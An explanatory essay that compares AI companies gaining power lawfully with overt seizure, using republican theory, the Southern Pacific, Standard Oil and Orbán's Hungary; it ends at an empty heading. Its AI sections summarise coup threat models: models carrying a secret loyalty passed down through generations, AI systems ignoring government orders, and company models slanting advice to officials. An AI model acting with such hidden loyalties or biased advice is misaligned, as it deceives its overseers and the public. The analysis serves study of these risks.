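# Gradual lawful accumulation of power by AI companies compared with overt seizure

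## What counts as seizing power and what counts as accumulating it lawfully

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the most capable AI models. A few people (the founders, the chief executive and whoever controls the voting shares) direct each company. Researchers and political writers have begun to ask whether and how these insiders could gain power over a whole society.

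Overt seizure means taking control of a state or its key institutions by force, hacking or open defiance of the law. Lawful accumulation means gaining influence over public decisions through steps that are each legal, or that no authority treats as a crime. A company might do this by winning government contracts, lobbying for favourable rules, funding candidates, or coming to control much of the information that officials and voters rely on.

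Overt seizure and lawful accumulation can both lead to power concentration, in which a small group makes decisions that others can no longer contest or undo, but neither has to. Many coups fail, and much lobbying wins only modest gains, such as a tax break or a delay. The distinction between the two routes matters because the usual doubts about AI coups, such as that soldiers would resist or someone would reveal the plot, may not apply to a company that never breaks the law.

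### The space between the two routes

Real gains of power often fall somewhere between an ordinary sales contract and tanks outside parliament. It helps to put them on a scale.

| Kind of act | Example for an AI company | Where the law stands |
|---|---|---|
| Legal under existing rules | Selling a ministry the software it runs on | The law permits it |
| Legal after the company got the rules changed | Winning a statute that stops local governments from regulating the company | The law permits it because the company helped to rewrite the law |
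| Unlawful but unpunished | Breaking a privacy rule that the regulator declines to enforce | The law forbids it on paper |
| Overt seizure | Hacking military systems to remove a government | The law forbids it, and the company has overpowered the enforcers |

Industries routinely lobby for laws that favor them. This is legal, and legislators are free to refuse. It still deserves scrutiny, because a company's compliance with a rule it helped write is weak evidence that the rule restrains it.

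Unlawful acts that go unpunished are harder to classify, because a successful coup also goes unpunished. The classification depends on why nobody prosecuted. If a prosecutor could have brought the case but chose not to, the company is still answerable to the next prosecutor, so the act belongs with lawful accumulation, even though "lawful" describes it poorly. If the company made the people who would have brought the case unable to do so, the act is a seizure.

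The scale classifies how a company gains power, but it is a poor measure of how much power the company gains, so deciding when to worry takes a separate test. A legal merger may matter for decades, while a small regulatory offence may gain a company almost nothing.

### Domination and reversibility

Unions, churches, charities and companies all lobby, and a country that stopped them would be less democratic, so influence alone isn't objectionable. Republican political philosophy (unrelated to the American party) offers an account of when it becomes objectionable. Its modern form comes mainly from Quentin Skinner and Philip Pettit, who understand freedom as non-domination, meaning that people are free to the extent that nobody holds uncontrolled power over them.

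The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the stock example of a slave whose master is kind and seldom interferes. Republicans think this slave is plainly unfree, because the master can still whip him any day. They reject the view that freedom means only being left alone, since it implies that the slave is fairly free and becomes freer each time he finds a new way to keep the master in a good mood. Joseph Priestley made the same point about unused power in 1769, when he argued that a parliament that could compel the lightly taxed American colonies to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

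Republican political theorists worry about domination by private parties as well as by the state, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces to the Roman terms *dominium* and *imperium*, respectively. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies the idea to technology companies. He uses Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Hamilton argues that the people who run advertising and social media algorithms have this kind of power over elections, because their companies operate across borders and change their products faster than national institutions can respond. The argument is philosophical and its examples predate today's frontier models, but it shows that the concept of domination applies to companies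 with little modification.

Most republican theorists deny that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination at all, because the powerful can take back what they have promised. On this view, an AI company's published policy on how it will use its models does not reduce domination unless outsiders can hold the company to it. This applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI or Google. Some philosophers disagree and think the character of the powerful is part of what their subjects object to, but even they accept that outside checks are necessary.

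Republican theorists disagree about what counts as control over power. On a procedural account, effective rules that everyone knows are enough, while a democratic account requires that the people affected control the power, directly or indirectly. Pettit gives the example of a woman who hands a friend the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice. The friend can refuse her a drink, but he doesn't dominate her because he answers to her. If an AI company ran part of a welfare system under a strict, public contract, its power would probably count as controlled on the procedural account. On the democratic account, that would also depend on whether the people who rely on the benefits had any say in the terms.

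The standard objection is that if bare capacity amounts to domination, everyone dominates everyone, and the word no longer identifies an injustice. A strong person could overpower a weak one, and any crowd could gang up on a passer-by. Philosophers call this the problem of cheap domination. A common reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, is to count only what someone can do without risking sanctions from others. A cloud provider is physically able to switch off a hospital's systems tomorrow, but if that would bring a ruinous lawsuit and send its other customers to a competitor, it could not do so with much impunity.

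One can check this in a particular case by asking how reversible a gain in power is, meaning whether voters, courts, officials or rivals could still undo it, how easily and how fast. Suppose an agency buys an AI system on a contract it can end with a month's notice, and two competitors could take over the work. The supplier then has ordinary commercial influence. Suppose instead that the agency has let go the staff who used to do the work and would need three years to switch. It still has the legal right to leave, but leaving has become so expensive (vendor lock-in) that the supplier can raise prices or refuse requests without much fear of losing the contract.

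The test has gaps. A power that voters can take back in four years may do permanent damage in the meantime. People also can't undo what they don't know about, which is one reason Pettit asks for more than elections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his version of democracy requires decision-makers to give reasons that the public can examine, an equal chance for everyone to object, and impartial forums to hear the objections. A secret gain in power fails to meet these requirements even if a court could legally reverse it.

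### Coups, and the lawful steps before them

The main account of overt seizure is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It starts from the fact that coups need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to keep offices running, and any of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work instead.

The three researchers derive three risk factors from this. The first is singular loyalty, where an army or a ministry might replace its staff with AI systems that openly obey one leader. The second is secret loyalty, which is harder to spot. A chief executive could have the company's AI systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass it on to the next, until the compromised models ran military equipment. The third is exclusive access, where a few people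 keep the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy to themselves. These factors reinforce each other. For example, exclusive access to AI research tools makes it easier to insert a loyalty that no auditor can find.

The paper names company leaders, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try to seize power. It says the danger depends on AI that outperforms top human experts in the relevant fields, and that the systems of early 2025 fell far short of that.

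Much of what Davidson and colleagues describe is legal for most of its course. In one of their invented scenarios, a company automates its own research, raises trillions of dollars and builds a vast base of factories and general-purpose robots. This becomes a coup only when the government tries to break the company up and the chief executive orders the robots to make drones. Until then, the company has done little that a prosecutor would recognise as a crime. When they discuss how an AI model could refuse to help with a coup, Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misuse they fear differs only in degree from legal activities such as lobbying. They add that inserting a secret loyalty into a model might not technically be illegal, so companies and governments would have to prohibit it separately.

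The line between seizing power and accumulating it lawfully is also blurry in older forms of seizure. The Forethought report counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups have since become less common, and concern has shifted towards backsliding, in which a head of state removes the checks on their own power from within the political system. Backsliding sometimes ends in dictatorship. Hadshar has written elsewhere that the point at which it becomes an "executive coup" is blurry and political.

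### Concentration without a coup

That remark comes from *Extreme power concentration*, an overview Hadshar wrote for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to work on global problems. The overview is broader than the coup report, since power grabs are one of the three dynamics it covers.

If AI replaces most human labour, governments may come to draw most of their revenue from AI companies and lose a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content. Hadshar compares this to states that depend on oil revenue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar estimated that oil provides roughly 30% of government revenue in Norway, a stable democracy, and about 70% in the Gulf states, which mostly aren't democracies. This contrast could mean that strong institutions protect a country, or that Norway hasn't depended on oil enough to test whether they do.

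The third dynamic is epistemic interference, the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. It could result from secrecy, from AI advisers biased towards their makers, or from change too fast to follow. Hadshar considers it the least studied of the three and doubts that it would produce extreme concentration of power without the other two.

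An invented scenario shows how they might combine. In 2029 a US company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. Fearing China, the government merges American AI development into a secret project under a nine-seat council. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal tax. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind US AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex technology, predict collapse if the merger is blocked, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 Apex and its merger partner filter most of what officials and citizens read, and their executives could seize control outright but have no need to.

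This is fiction and shows only that such a path is conceivable, but it is useful for testing the definitions. The council seats, the supply contracts and the merger are all legal. The slanted advice belongs in the middle of the scale, since Apex hides it and it's unclear what crime it would be. The accumulation of power becomes irreversible well before anyone could stage a coup. The key moment is the failed attempt to stop the merger, when the only official with the authority to block it depends on the company's own models to judge the consequences of doing so.

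After that point things would probably get worse. Hadshar argues that extreme concentration would be unusually hard to undo, because strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. AI systems could also keep serving a dictator's aims after the dictator dies. Elections might continue throughout. In the interview, Hadshar described a country where people still vote, but biased AI systems help parties pick candidates and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

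80,000 Hours reports that the experts it consulted disagree about how much weight each dynamic deserves. Hadshar and Davidson wrote the coup report together, but Davidson sees power grabs as more central, while Hadshar puts more weight on money and information. The evidence on both sides is thin.

*New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's forum post about the overview, gives a serious reason not to dismiss coups as a distraction from the gradual route. If the worst outcome is rule by one person, who might have peculiar values and never reconsider them, it is difficult to get there without a power grab at some point. Wealth and lobbying tend to leave several winners, who watch each other. On this argument, the grab is the step that matters most, and a long run of lawful gains may be its early stage. Hadshar adds that it isn't clear whether prevention works best late, when the grab is visible, or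 early, when it looks like a gradual erosion of checks and balances.

The reply is strong if the worry is a single ruler, since lawful accumulation then matters mostly as preparation for a seizure. But some of the people working on this, as Hadshar notes, also fear hundreds or thousands of people holding unchecked power, and a group of that size could get there without ever seizing it. Republican theory supports their concern, because it holds that a citizen who can't contest the decisions of forty executives is dominated, even if the executives don't trust each other. Lawful accumulation and seizure can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Hadshar describes a chief executive whose secretly loyal AI systems ignore certain government orders and obey others, so he never has to take over a radio station, and it might be hard to say when he seized power.

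In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, a Guardian essay from July 2026, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan E. Sanders (2026) call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies the greatest existential risk facing society today. Their argument does not depend on superhuman AI. US companies are spending about three quarters of a trillion dollars on data centres in 2026, and Schneier and Sanders consider even that small compared with the goal of capturing the value that whole industries now create, from software to legal services. The money also goes into politics, including primary elections where groups linked to rival AI companies back opposite sides. Their follow-up essay a month later, *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), argues that the problem is who controls the technology, and calls for higher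 taxes on profits, strict antitrust enforcement and company duties that extend beyond majority shareholders.

These are opinion pieces, and their figures don't support the word "greatest". Spending on data centres reflects ambition and capital, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone can still refuse the spender. Hadshar would also dispute part of the claim. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said that if AI stopped improving, AI companies' influence would stay within the historical range, which would be a moderate concern rather than an extreme one. The disagreement is about whether the danger comes from what AI will be able to do or from what people can already do with large fortunes. Cases from before AI are useful here because they show how much power companies gained through money and law without it.

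### Four questions for every case

Comparing a railroad of the 1870s with an AI company of 2026 requires asking the same four questions about both: what power did the company or leader gain, by what means, who could have stopped it, and did anyone reverse it? The means determine where a case falls on the scale from legal to overt. The other three answers are relevant to domination, and they show which checks existed and whether anyone used them.

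Schneier and Sanders describe a small dispute that shows how this works. Developers wanted to build a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle in Saline township, Michigan, a community of about 3,000 people. Local officials voted to reject it.

- **Power gained:** the developers got to build on a site where the local government had refused them.
- **Means:** they sued the township and obtained a settlement that let the project go ahead. Every step was legal.
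- **Who could have stopped it:** the township could have fought on in court, at a cost that a place of that size may not be able to bear. A judge could have ruled for it.
- **Reversal:** none by July 2026, when construction was starting.

Control of one data centre falls far short of power over a society, and a landowner who wins a zoning suit is exercising an ordinary right. The third answer is still uncomfortable, because the township settled even though it had a vote, access to a court and a legal right to refuse.

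## American railroads and Standard Oil, 1870 to 1914

For about thirty years, Californians were in much the same position as Saline township. They had elections, courts and, from 1879, a commission with a constitutional power to set railroad rates, yet the Southern Pacific Railroad mostly charged what it liked. Over the same decades, Standard Oil came to refine most of America's oil, and it remained dominant for almost twenty years after a state supreme court ruled against it. Both companies later lost much of this power through elections and lawsuits, which shows that people can slowly undo lawful accumulation.

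### The Southern Pacific in California

Four Sacramento merchants, Collis Huntington, Leland Stanford, Mark Hopkins and Charles Crocker, built the Central Pacific, the western part of the first transcontinental railroad, which opened in 1869. They then bought or crushed competing lines and ran the Central Pacific and the Southern Pacific as one system. Stanford was governor of California when construction began, and later a US senator. *Chapters on the History of the Southern Pacific* (Daggett, 1922) draws on Huntington's private letters, which came out in court proceedings and are good evidence of what the founders thought they were doing.

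Congress helped pay for railroad construction with loans and grants of public land along the track. The grants were legal, but some came with conditions. In Oregon, a line that the Southern Pacific absorbed in 1887 held a grant of about 3.8 million acres. The railroad could sell this land only to actual settlers, in lots of at most 160 acres, for no more than $2.50 an acre. Of the 820,000 acres it sold between 1894 and 1903, about 370,000 went to 38 buyers at higher prices, and one buyer took 45,000 acres. The railroad stopped selling the land in 1903.

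The federal government took eight years of litigation to settle the matter. In 1916 Congress took back the unsold land but allowed the railroad a total of $2.50 per acre of the original grant, including what it had already received. The company therefore received roughly what it would have earned by obeying the law. Its conduct was unlawful but went unpunished for decades, although prosecutors could have acted at any time and eventually did.

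Freight rates caused more anger, and by 1868 nearly everyone in some districts along the line seemed to have signed petitions to lower them. The legislature created a board of transportation commissioners in 1876, but the railroads refused to file the reports the law required, and the board couldn't make them. Then drought, failing silver mines and unemployment brought riots and a new Workingmen's Party, and in 1879 California adopted a new constitution. It gave three elected commissioners the power to set rates and inspect the companies' books, with fines and prison for anyone who disobeyed their orders.

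Daggett describes how the railroad survived the new commission. One of the first three commissioners, George Stoneman, wanted lower rates. The second, J. S. Cone, was a rich rancher and a friend of Stanford's. The third, C. J. Beerstecher, was a poor San Francisco lawyer whom Stoneman had expected to side with working people. The commission adopted the railroad's existing rates and accounting system. In 1881 it approved some reductions, but Cone took the new tables to the railroad's offices for comment. The railroad agreed not to contest the freight cuts, which mainly helped farmers in the north of the state, and Cone agreed not to press the cut in passenger fares. These freight cuts were the only reductions the commission achieved in two years and seven months.

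Cone meanwhile bought 34,000 acres from the railroad for about $29,000. The railroad's land agent had refused to sell part of the tract to a settler who seems to have been entitled to it. The agent explained that the commissioners now had greater powers than the Czar of Russia and that he could not risk quarreling with one. Cone also made about $100,000 by buying a ranch and reselling it within months to the Southern Pacific's treasurer. Beerstecher, whose law practice had brought in perhaps $50 a month, finished his term at least $12,000 richer. A legislative committee concluded that Beerstecher must have taken bribes and that Cone had sacrificed the state's interests to his friendship with Stanford. Daggett considers the evidence circumstantial but convincing. The chapter ends with the committee's report and mentions no prosecution.

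Bribery was probably a small part of the railroad's political work, though. Daggett thinks the public overestimated it, because a company with jobs, legal fees, special rates and new branch lines to offer seldom needed to buy a vote. Much of this was legal:

- The railroad gave free passes to legislators, members of Congress and judges. The 1879 constitution banned passes for state officials, so a favour that was lawful in 1878 was unlawful two years later.
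- It hired members of Congress while legislation that affected it was pending. Huntington maintained that this was legitimate.
- Huntington lobbied over who sat on the committees that dealt with railroads. In 1877 he reported that the Senate's was "just what we want it".
- In Arizona he proposed to work through local newspapers and have "the people" call for a charter. It would have freed the line from taxes, and from any interference with rates until its shares paid 10%. The company got favourable legislation there in 1887.

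The Arizona plan counts as legal because the company got the rules changed. It also depended on hiding the company's role, since Huntington thought the plan would cost less if other people appeared to be behind it.

The word "dominated" probably fits the railroad's influence over rate policy and party nominations better than its influence over the whole government of California. History News Network's *Why Did California Adopt the Recall?* describes a single company dominating the state's politics from 1879 to 1910. Huntington himself said in 1890 that men who wanted to be constables thought they first had to ask at the railroad's offices, but he was trying to discredit Stanford at the time. Many of the other sweeping claims come from the railroad's enemies. Daggett accepts that fifty years of such accusations are fair evidence of some truth, but also shows Huntington losing important fights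 in Washington. Stoneman, the commissioner who had opposed the railroad, went on to become governor.

The reversal took about five years. In 1906 federal agents helped investigate bribery in San Francisco, and the trials that followed sent the city's political boss, Abraham Ruef, to prison, though most other defendants escaped conviction. After a notoriously corrupt legislative session in 1907, two newspaper editors, Chester Rowell and Edward Dickson, organised reform Republicans across the state, according to *The Progressive Movement and Its Impact on California Politics*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter. Their 1910 candidate for governor, Hiram Johnson, had been a prosecutor in the bribery trials and campaigned almost entirely against the railroad. He won with 177,000 votes to 155,000 for the Democrat, who also opposed the railroad.

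Johnson was not hostile to business. *After 100 Years, It's Time To Stop Bashing The Railroad*, a 2011 opinion piece in Fox and Hounds Daily, points out that oil, farming, banking, property and manufacturing interests backed him because they were unhappy customers of the Southern Pacific. It adds that the railroad's influence was already declining by 1910, so the election may have completed a change that was under way.

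In 1911 the new legislature strengthened the railroad commission, and voters approved the initiative, the referendum and the recall, which let citizens write laws, block them and remove officials. The California State Archives' *Inventory of the Public Utilities Commission Records. Part I, 1979* (1979) traces the modern commission's authority to these laws and credits a 1909 act with the power to fix maximum rates. But the constitution had already given commissioners a power to set rates in 1879, so the bigger change was that people who wanted to use it now held office. W. W. Norton notes that moneyed interests now make the most use of the initiative, referendum and recall, and that no initiative run entirely by volunteers has succeeded since 1984.

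### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. Refiners sold much the same kerosene, so shipping costs mattered a great deal, and Standard shipped enough to demand rebates. Railroads charged everyone the published rate, then secretly refunded part of it to Standard. In 1871 Rockefeller's circle and several railroads planned a harsher scheme through the South Improvement Company, whose members would also have collected part of the freight charges their competitors paid. Oil producers revolted, and Pennsylvania suspended the company's charter in April 1872 before it had shipped any oil.

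Railroads continued to give ordinary rebates, which no federal statute banned until 1887. Rebates were only part of Standard's advantage. Strub notes in *With Iron Interlaced*, a history of early railroad regulation, that the company's size already let it undercut smaller producers. The price of kerosene fell steeply as the company grew, so competitors complained more than consumers did.

By about 1880 Standard controlled roughly 90% of American oil refining. Companies could not freely own shares in other companies, especially across state lines, so Standard's lawyer, Samuel Dodd, devised an arrangement that avoided this limit. In 1882 the company's 41 investors transferred their shares in all the separate firms to nine trustees, who voted them as a block. In return, the investors received certificates that paid dividends. This allowed one small group to run an industry across many states,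 although no state had chartered a company to do so.

In 1892 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that Standard's Ohio company had broken its charter by handing control to the trustees. The trustees formally dissolved the trust, but the federal government later alleged that the way they did it left the same people in control. Frank Monnett, Ohio's attorney general, took the company back to court in the late 1890s for failing to comply. His term ended before the case was settled.

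By then New Jersey had changed its law to let one company hold the shares of others, and the state earned a good income from the fees. In 1899 Standard's owners turned their New Jersey company into the parent of the rest, raising its capital from $10 million to $110 million and exchanging the new shares for shares in the subsidiaries. This gave a lawful form to the arrangement that Ohio had forbidden, and Standard had needed only one of the 45 states to allow it.

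Standard's political spending was mostly legal too. It gave $250,000 to William McKinley's presidential campaign in 1896, when companies could still fund federal candidates directly. Congress banned such contributions in the Tillman Act of 1907, after investigators found that life insurers had been giving money to Republican campaigns. (The ban still stands, but companies can now give to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give to candidates.) In 1908 the publisher William Randolph Hearst revealed letters showing that Standard had paid Joseph Foraker while he was a senator from Ohio. Foraker said the money was for legal work, but his Senate career soon ended.

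The Sherman Act of 1890 made it a federal crime to restrain or monopolise interstate trade, which gave prosecutors a law to use against Standard, but they brought few cases under it for a decade. Ida Tarbell, whose father had been one of the independent oilmen, published a long investigation of the company from 1902 to 1904, and Theodore Roosevelt's administration sued to dissolve it in 1906. In a separate case, a federal judge fined a Standard subsidiary $29 million in 1907 for taking illegal rebates, but an appeals court threw the fine out a year later. In the dissolution suit, a federal circuit court ordered the break-up in 1909, and the Supreme Court upheld the order unanimously, as the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)* recounts.

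In *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Standard but held that the Sherman Act forbids only "unreasonable or undue" restraints of trade. This reading favored big companies, and Dodd had argued for it years earlier. Standard's owners also kept their wealth, since they received shares in each of the more than thirty successor companies, and those shares soon rose in value. Competition had already reduced the company's share of refining to about two thirds before the ruling, as new oilfields in Texas and elsewhere produced rivals such as Gulf and Texaco.

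### How the first federal regulator lost its powers

The Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal agency to regulate a private industry, also oversaw railroad rates and rebates. Congress created it in 1887, a year after the Supreme Court had largely barred states from regulating rates on interstate journeys. The Interstate Commerce Act banned rebates and pools, in which railroads shared out traffic to keep prices up. It also barred railroads from charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line under similar conditions. But railroads could easily challenge the commission's rulings in court. In the first such case, according to Strub, the judge ignored the commission's evidence and ordered a new investigation.

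Some railroad executives still wanted to abolish the commission. In December 1892 Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, raised the idea with Richard Olney, a Boston railroad lawyer, who advised against it. Olney wrote that the courts had already limited the commission so much that it supervised almost nothing, yet it still satisfied the public's demand for supervision. He also expected it to adopt more of the railroads' views over time. The wise course, he wrote, was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Olney became attorney general of the United States ten weeks later.

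Olney's letter is strong evidence of what a well-placed lawyer thought the railroads could get from a weak agency, but weaker evidence that they got it. It is often cited as proof of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, but Olney was describing damage that judges had done to the agency.

The Supreme Court weakened the commission further in 1897. In one case it ruled that the commission had no power to set rates, so the commission could declare a rate unreasonable but could not say what the railroad must charge instead. In the Alabama Midland case it read the condition about similar circumstances so strictly that, in Strub's summary, no two places were ever similar, and the rule on short trips became unenforceable. Ten years after its creation, the commission did little more than collect statistics. This was all lawful, since the railroads had used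 their right to appeal and the judges had agreed with them.

Congress restored the Interstate Commerce Commission's powers in stages. The Elkins Act of 1903, written by a lawyer for the Pennsylvania Railroad, strengthened the ban on rebates, which saved railroads the money they had been refunding to their largest customers, but it removed prison as a penalty. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set maximum rates, but only after a shipper complained and subject to court review. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 let the commission open its own inquiries and suspend rate increases before they took effect, and it required railroads to justify any increase. It also created a Commerce Court, which overturned the commission in 27 of its first 30 cases. Congress abolished the court after impeaching one of its judges for accepting favours from railroads.

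### Whom regulation served

Historians long treated these laws as a victory for farmers and other shippers over railroads that had resisted them. In 1965 Gabriel Kolko argued instead that railroads were the most important advocates of federal regulation, because they couldn't keep prices stable by themselves and found federal officials easier to influence than hostile state legislatures. He conceded that the railroads had not started the movement and that no law could have passed without support from shippers, but thought the railroads could always find some shippers to speak for them. Harbeson (1967), in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, sets out Kolko's argument before disputing it.

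Some evidence supports Kolko's thesis. The pools kept failing, and by 1886 a price war had cut rates by about 20%. That year, many railroad managers decided that regulation was coming and that they had better shape it. The Elkins Act also fits the thesis well, but Harbeson replies that nobody has shown that the act led to significantly higher published rates or unreasonable profits.

Kolko's thesis fits the following years less well. Strub reports that at hearings in 1905, 484 of 675 business groups favoured a stronger commission, and in 1911 the commission refused general rate increases that railroads in the East and West had requested. A critique on Econlib, an economics website, adds that Kolko blurred the difference between a commission that only publicises complaints and one that can set prices, so railroads that welcomed the first kind did not necessarily welcome the second. MasterResource,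 a free-market blog, quotes the railroad historian Maury Klein as saying that other scholars had "pretty thoroughly demolished" Kolko's version of capture. Kolko is probably more right about the years up to 1903, when railroads benefited from a weak commission, than about the years after 1906, when shippers and voters had made it stronger.

A commission's formal powers were also a poor guide to what it did. California's commissioners could set rates and see offenders fined or jailed, but they achieved almost nothing. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history, quotes a Senate committee's explanation that railroad managers obeyed the Massachusetts commission, which had much weaker powers, because they knew it had the support of the legislature and the public.

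The historian Richard White argues in *Railroaded* (2011) that the transcontinental railroads were both politically powerful and badly run. Their owners built too much track too early, enriched themselves through construction companies they also owned, and then needed politicians to keep the railroads in business. Huntington's letters support White's point about money trouble. In November 1877 he did not see how to get through that winter's fight in Congress and pay the January bills with less than $2 million. Daggett is kinder, crediting the founders with a system that eventually ran 11,000 miles of line. If White is right, a company can gain great political power without being especially competent, and financial weakness may even push it further into politics.

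### About thirty years

| Company | Dominant from | Officials had the legal power to act from | Reversal | Years of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Pacific | 1879 | 1879, the elected rate commission | 1910–11, Johnson's election and reforms | about 31 |
| Standard Oil | about 1880 | 1890, the Sherman Act | 1911, the break-up | about 31 |

The starting dates are judgement calls. One critic was already describing the Southern Pacific's founders as a third party in California politics in 1873, and counting from then would make the interval 37 years. Counting Standard's dominance from the 1882 trust would make its interval 29 years. The federal commission first got some power over rates 19 years after its creation, and got effective power over them after 23.

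Officials had legal means to act against the two companies for most of that time. California had its railroad commission throughout, and federal prosecutors had the Sherman Act for 21 years before Standard Oil's break-up. Neither company could claim that national security depended on it, as AT&T and the Pentagon later did when the telephone monopoly faced a break-up. The delay also protected the people responsible, since all four of the Southern Pacific's founders had died by 1900 and Rockefeller had retired long before Standard Oil was broken up.

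Labour played a much smaller part in the reversals than businesses that paid the freight bills or competed for the oil. The Workingmen's Party helped produce the 1879 constitution, but this gain was lost within two years, and in Los Angeles in 1906 labour groups opposed the reformers' candidate for mayor. Independent oil producers campaigned for the first federal railroad bill in 1878. In 1895 the sugar manufacturer Claus Spreckels pledged $500,000 towards a rival line in the San Joaquin Valley, though a larger railroad bought it soon after it was finished. Shippers filled the hearings of 1905, and merchants and growers helped pay for Johnson's campaign.

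Newspapers were able to take the case to voters because the railroad didn't own them all. Huntington once wrote that if a certain Sacramento paper were his, he would "control it or burn it". Voters then decided the outcome in California. They acted less directly against Standard Oil, by electing presidents and state attorneys general who were willing to sue.

The merchants and growers could afford this fight because they had incomes of their own. The Southern Pacific could overcharge a wheat farmer, but it couldn't grow wheat itself and needed his crop to fill its trains. An AI company might learn to do its customers' work, and Schneier and Sanders think the current spending is meant to capture the value of whole industries. Businesses in those industries would then have less money to spend on a campaign like Johnson's. Their owners and workers could still vote, but in California the votes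 had been there since 1879, and it took angry customers and independent editors to turn them against the railroad.

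## Hungary under Orbán, and alliances between governments and technology firms

Unlike in California, where a company dominated the officials who were supposed to regulate it, in Hungary a politician was in charge. After 2010 Prime Minister Viktor Orbán used new laws to remove the checks on his own power, while friendly businessmen grew rich from public contracts and bought up much of the press. Insiders at AI companies could gain power through this kind of alliance, so it matters whether they or the politicians control it. Hungary is also a recent test of whether power gained this way can be reversed, because voters removed Orbán in April 2026.

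### Autocratic legalism

*Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) describes leaders who win a genuine election and then use the law to dismantle the constitutional system that brought them to power. The political scientist Javier Corrales coined the phrase to describe Hugo Chávez's rule in Venezuela, and he also applied it to twisting existing laws or not enforcing them. Scheppele, a legal scholar, emphasizes the making of new laws more.

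Each change looks ordinary because leaders like Orbán copy rules from respectable democracies and leave out the safeguards. American politicians can draw electoral districts to suit themselves, but the districts must have nearly equal populations. Germany lets district sizes vary by up to 15% from the average, but parties' seats in parliament still match their shares of the national vote. A leader who combines American line-drawing with German variation in size, without either safeguard, can steal an election.

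Opponents lose jobs, licences or advertising but rarely go to prison. These losses can look like bad luck in business. A few small critical newspapers survive. Scheppele concedes that such leaders may be right when they defend a single rule by pointing to another democracy that has it. Her main warning sign is therefore a sustained attack on the institutions meant to check the leader.

### How Orbán did it

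Hungary is Scheppele's main example. In 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68% of the seats with 53% of the vote. Parliament had a single chamber, and two thirds of its members could amend the constitution, so Fidesz could change any law. It passed a new constitution in 2011 with only its own side's votes, and gave its appointees longer terms so that they would outlast a normal government.

Fidesz took three years to capture the constitutional court. It added judges but also let individuals bring complaints to the court, so critics couldn't easily tell whether the new judges were there to pack the court or to handle a heavier workload. In the ordinary courts, Fidesz lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies because the most senior judges ran the courts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the change in 2012, but the government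 had already filled many of the posts.

The head of the Supreme Court, András Baka, also lost his job. He had criticised the reforms. A new rule required the court's president to have served five years as a judge in Hungary, and Baka's 17 years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights didn't count towards this.

A new election law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199 and redrew the districts. It abolished the second round of voting, in which opposition parties had been able to unite behind one candidate. It also credited each district winner's surplus votes to that party's national list, which helped the largest party win list seats as well as districts. Fidesz could then keep its two-thirds majority with fewer votes.

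| Election | Largest party | Share of party-list vote | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 71% |

Public contracts enriched business owners allied with Orbán. Lőrinc Mészáros, a gas fitter from Orbán's home village, became the richest man in Hungary, and once credited God, luck and Orbán for his success. The investigative outlet Átlátszó counted about €826 million in public contracts for his family's companies in 2018, 93% of it funded by the EU. Elios, once part-owned by Orbán's son-in-law, won a series of street-lighting contracts. The EU's anti-fraud office found serious irregularities in these projects and recommended recovering about €44 million, but Hungarian police closed their investigation in 2018. Technology was part of the system too. In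 2023 the telecoms group 4iG and the Hungarian state together bought Vodafone's Hungarian business.

The same owners bought newspapers, broadcasters and websites. Spike (2026), in *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán’s defeat*, an Associated Press report, cites a study that found up to 90% of state advertising went to outlets that supported Fidesz. The state was the country's largest advertiser, so this money kept friendly outlets in business and made it hard for critical ones to compete. In 2016 an investor with ties to Orbán bought the parent company of Népszabadság, the largest political daily, and the paper suddenly closed.

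In November 2018 the owners gave more than 470 outlets to the new Central European Press and Media Foundation. A merger of that size would normally have needed approval from the competition authority, but Orbán signed a decree that exempted it from review by declaring it to be of national strategic importance. The Constitutional Court upheld the decree in 2020. The merger was legal because the government had changed the rules for it. By one independent analysis, Fidesz came to control about 80% of the media market.

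### The 2026 election and what followed

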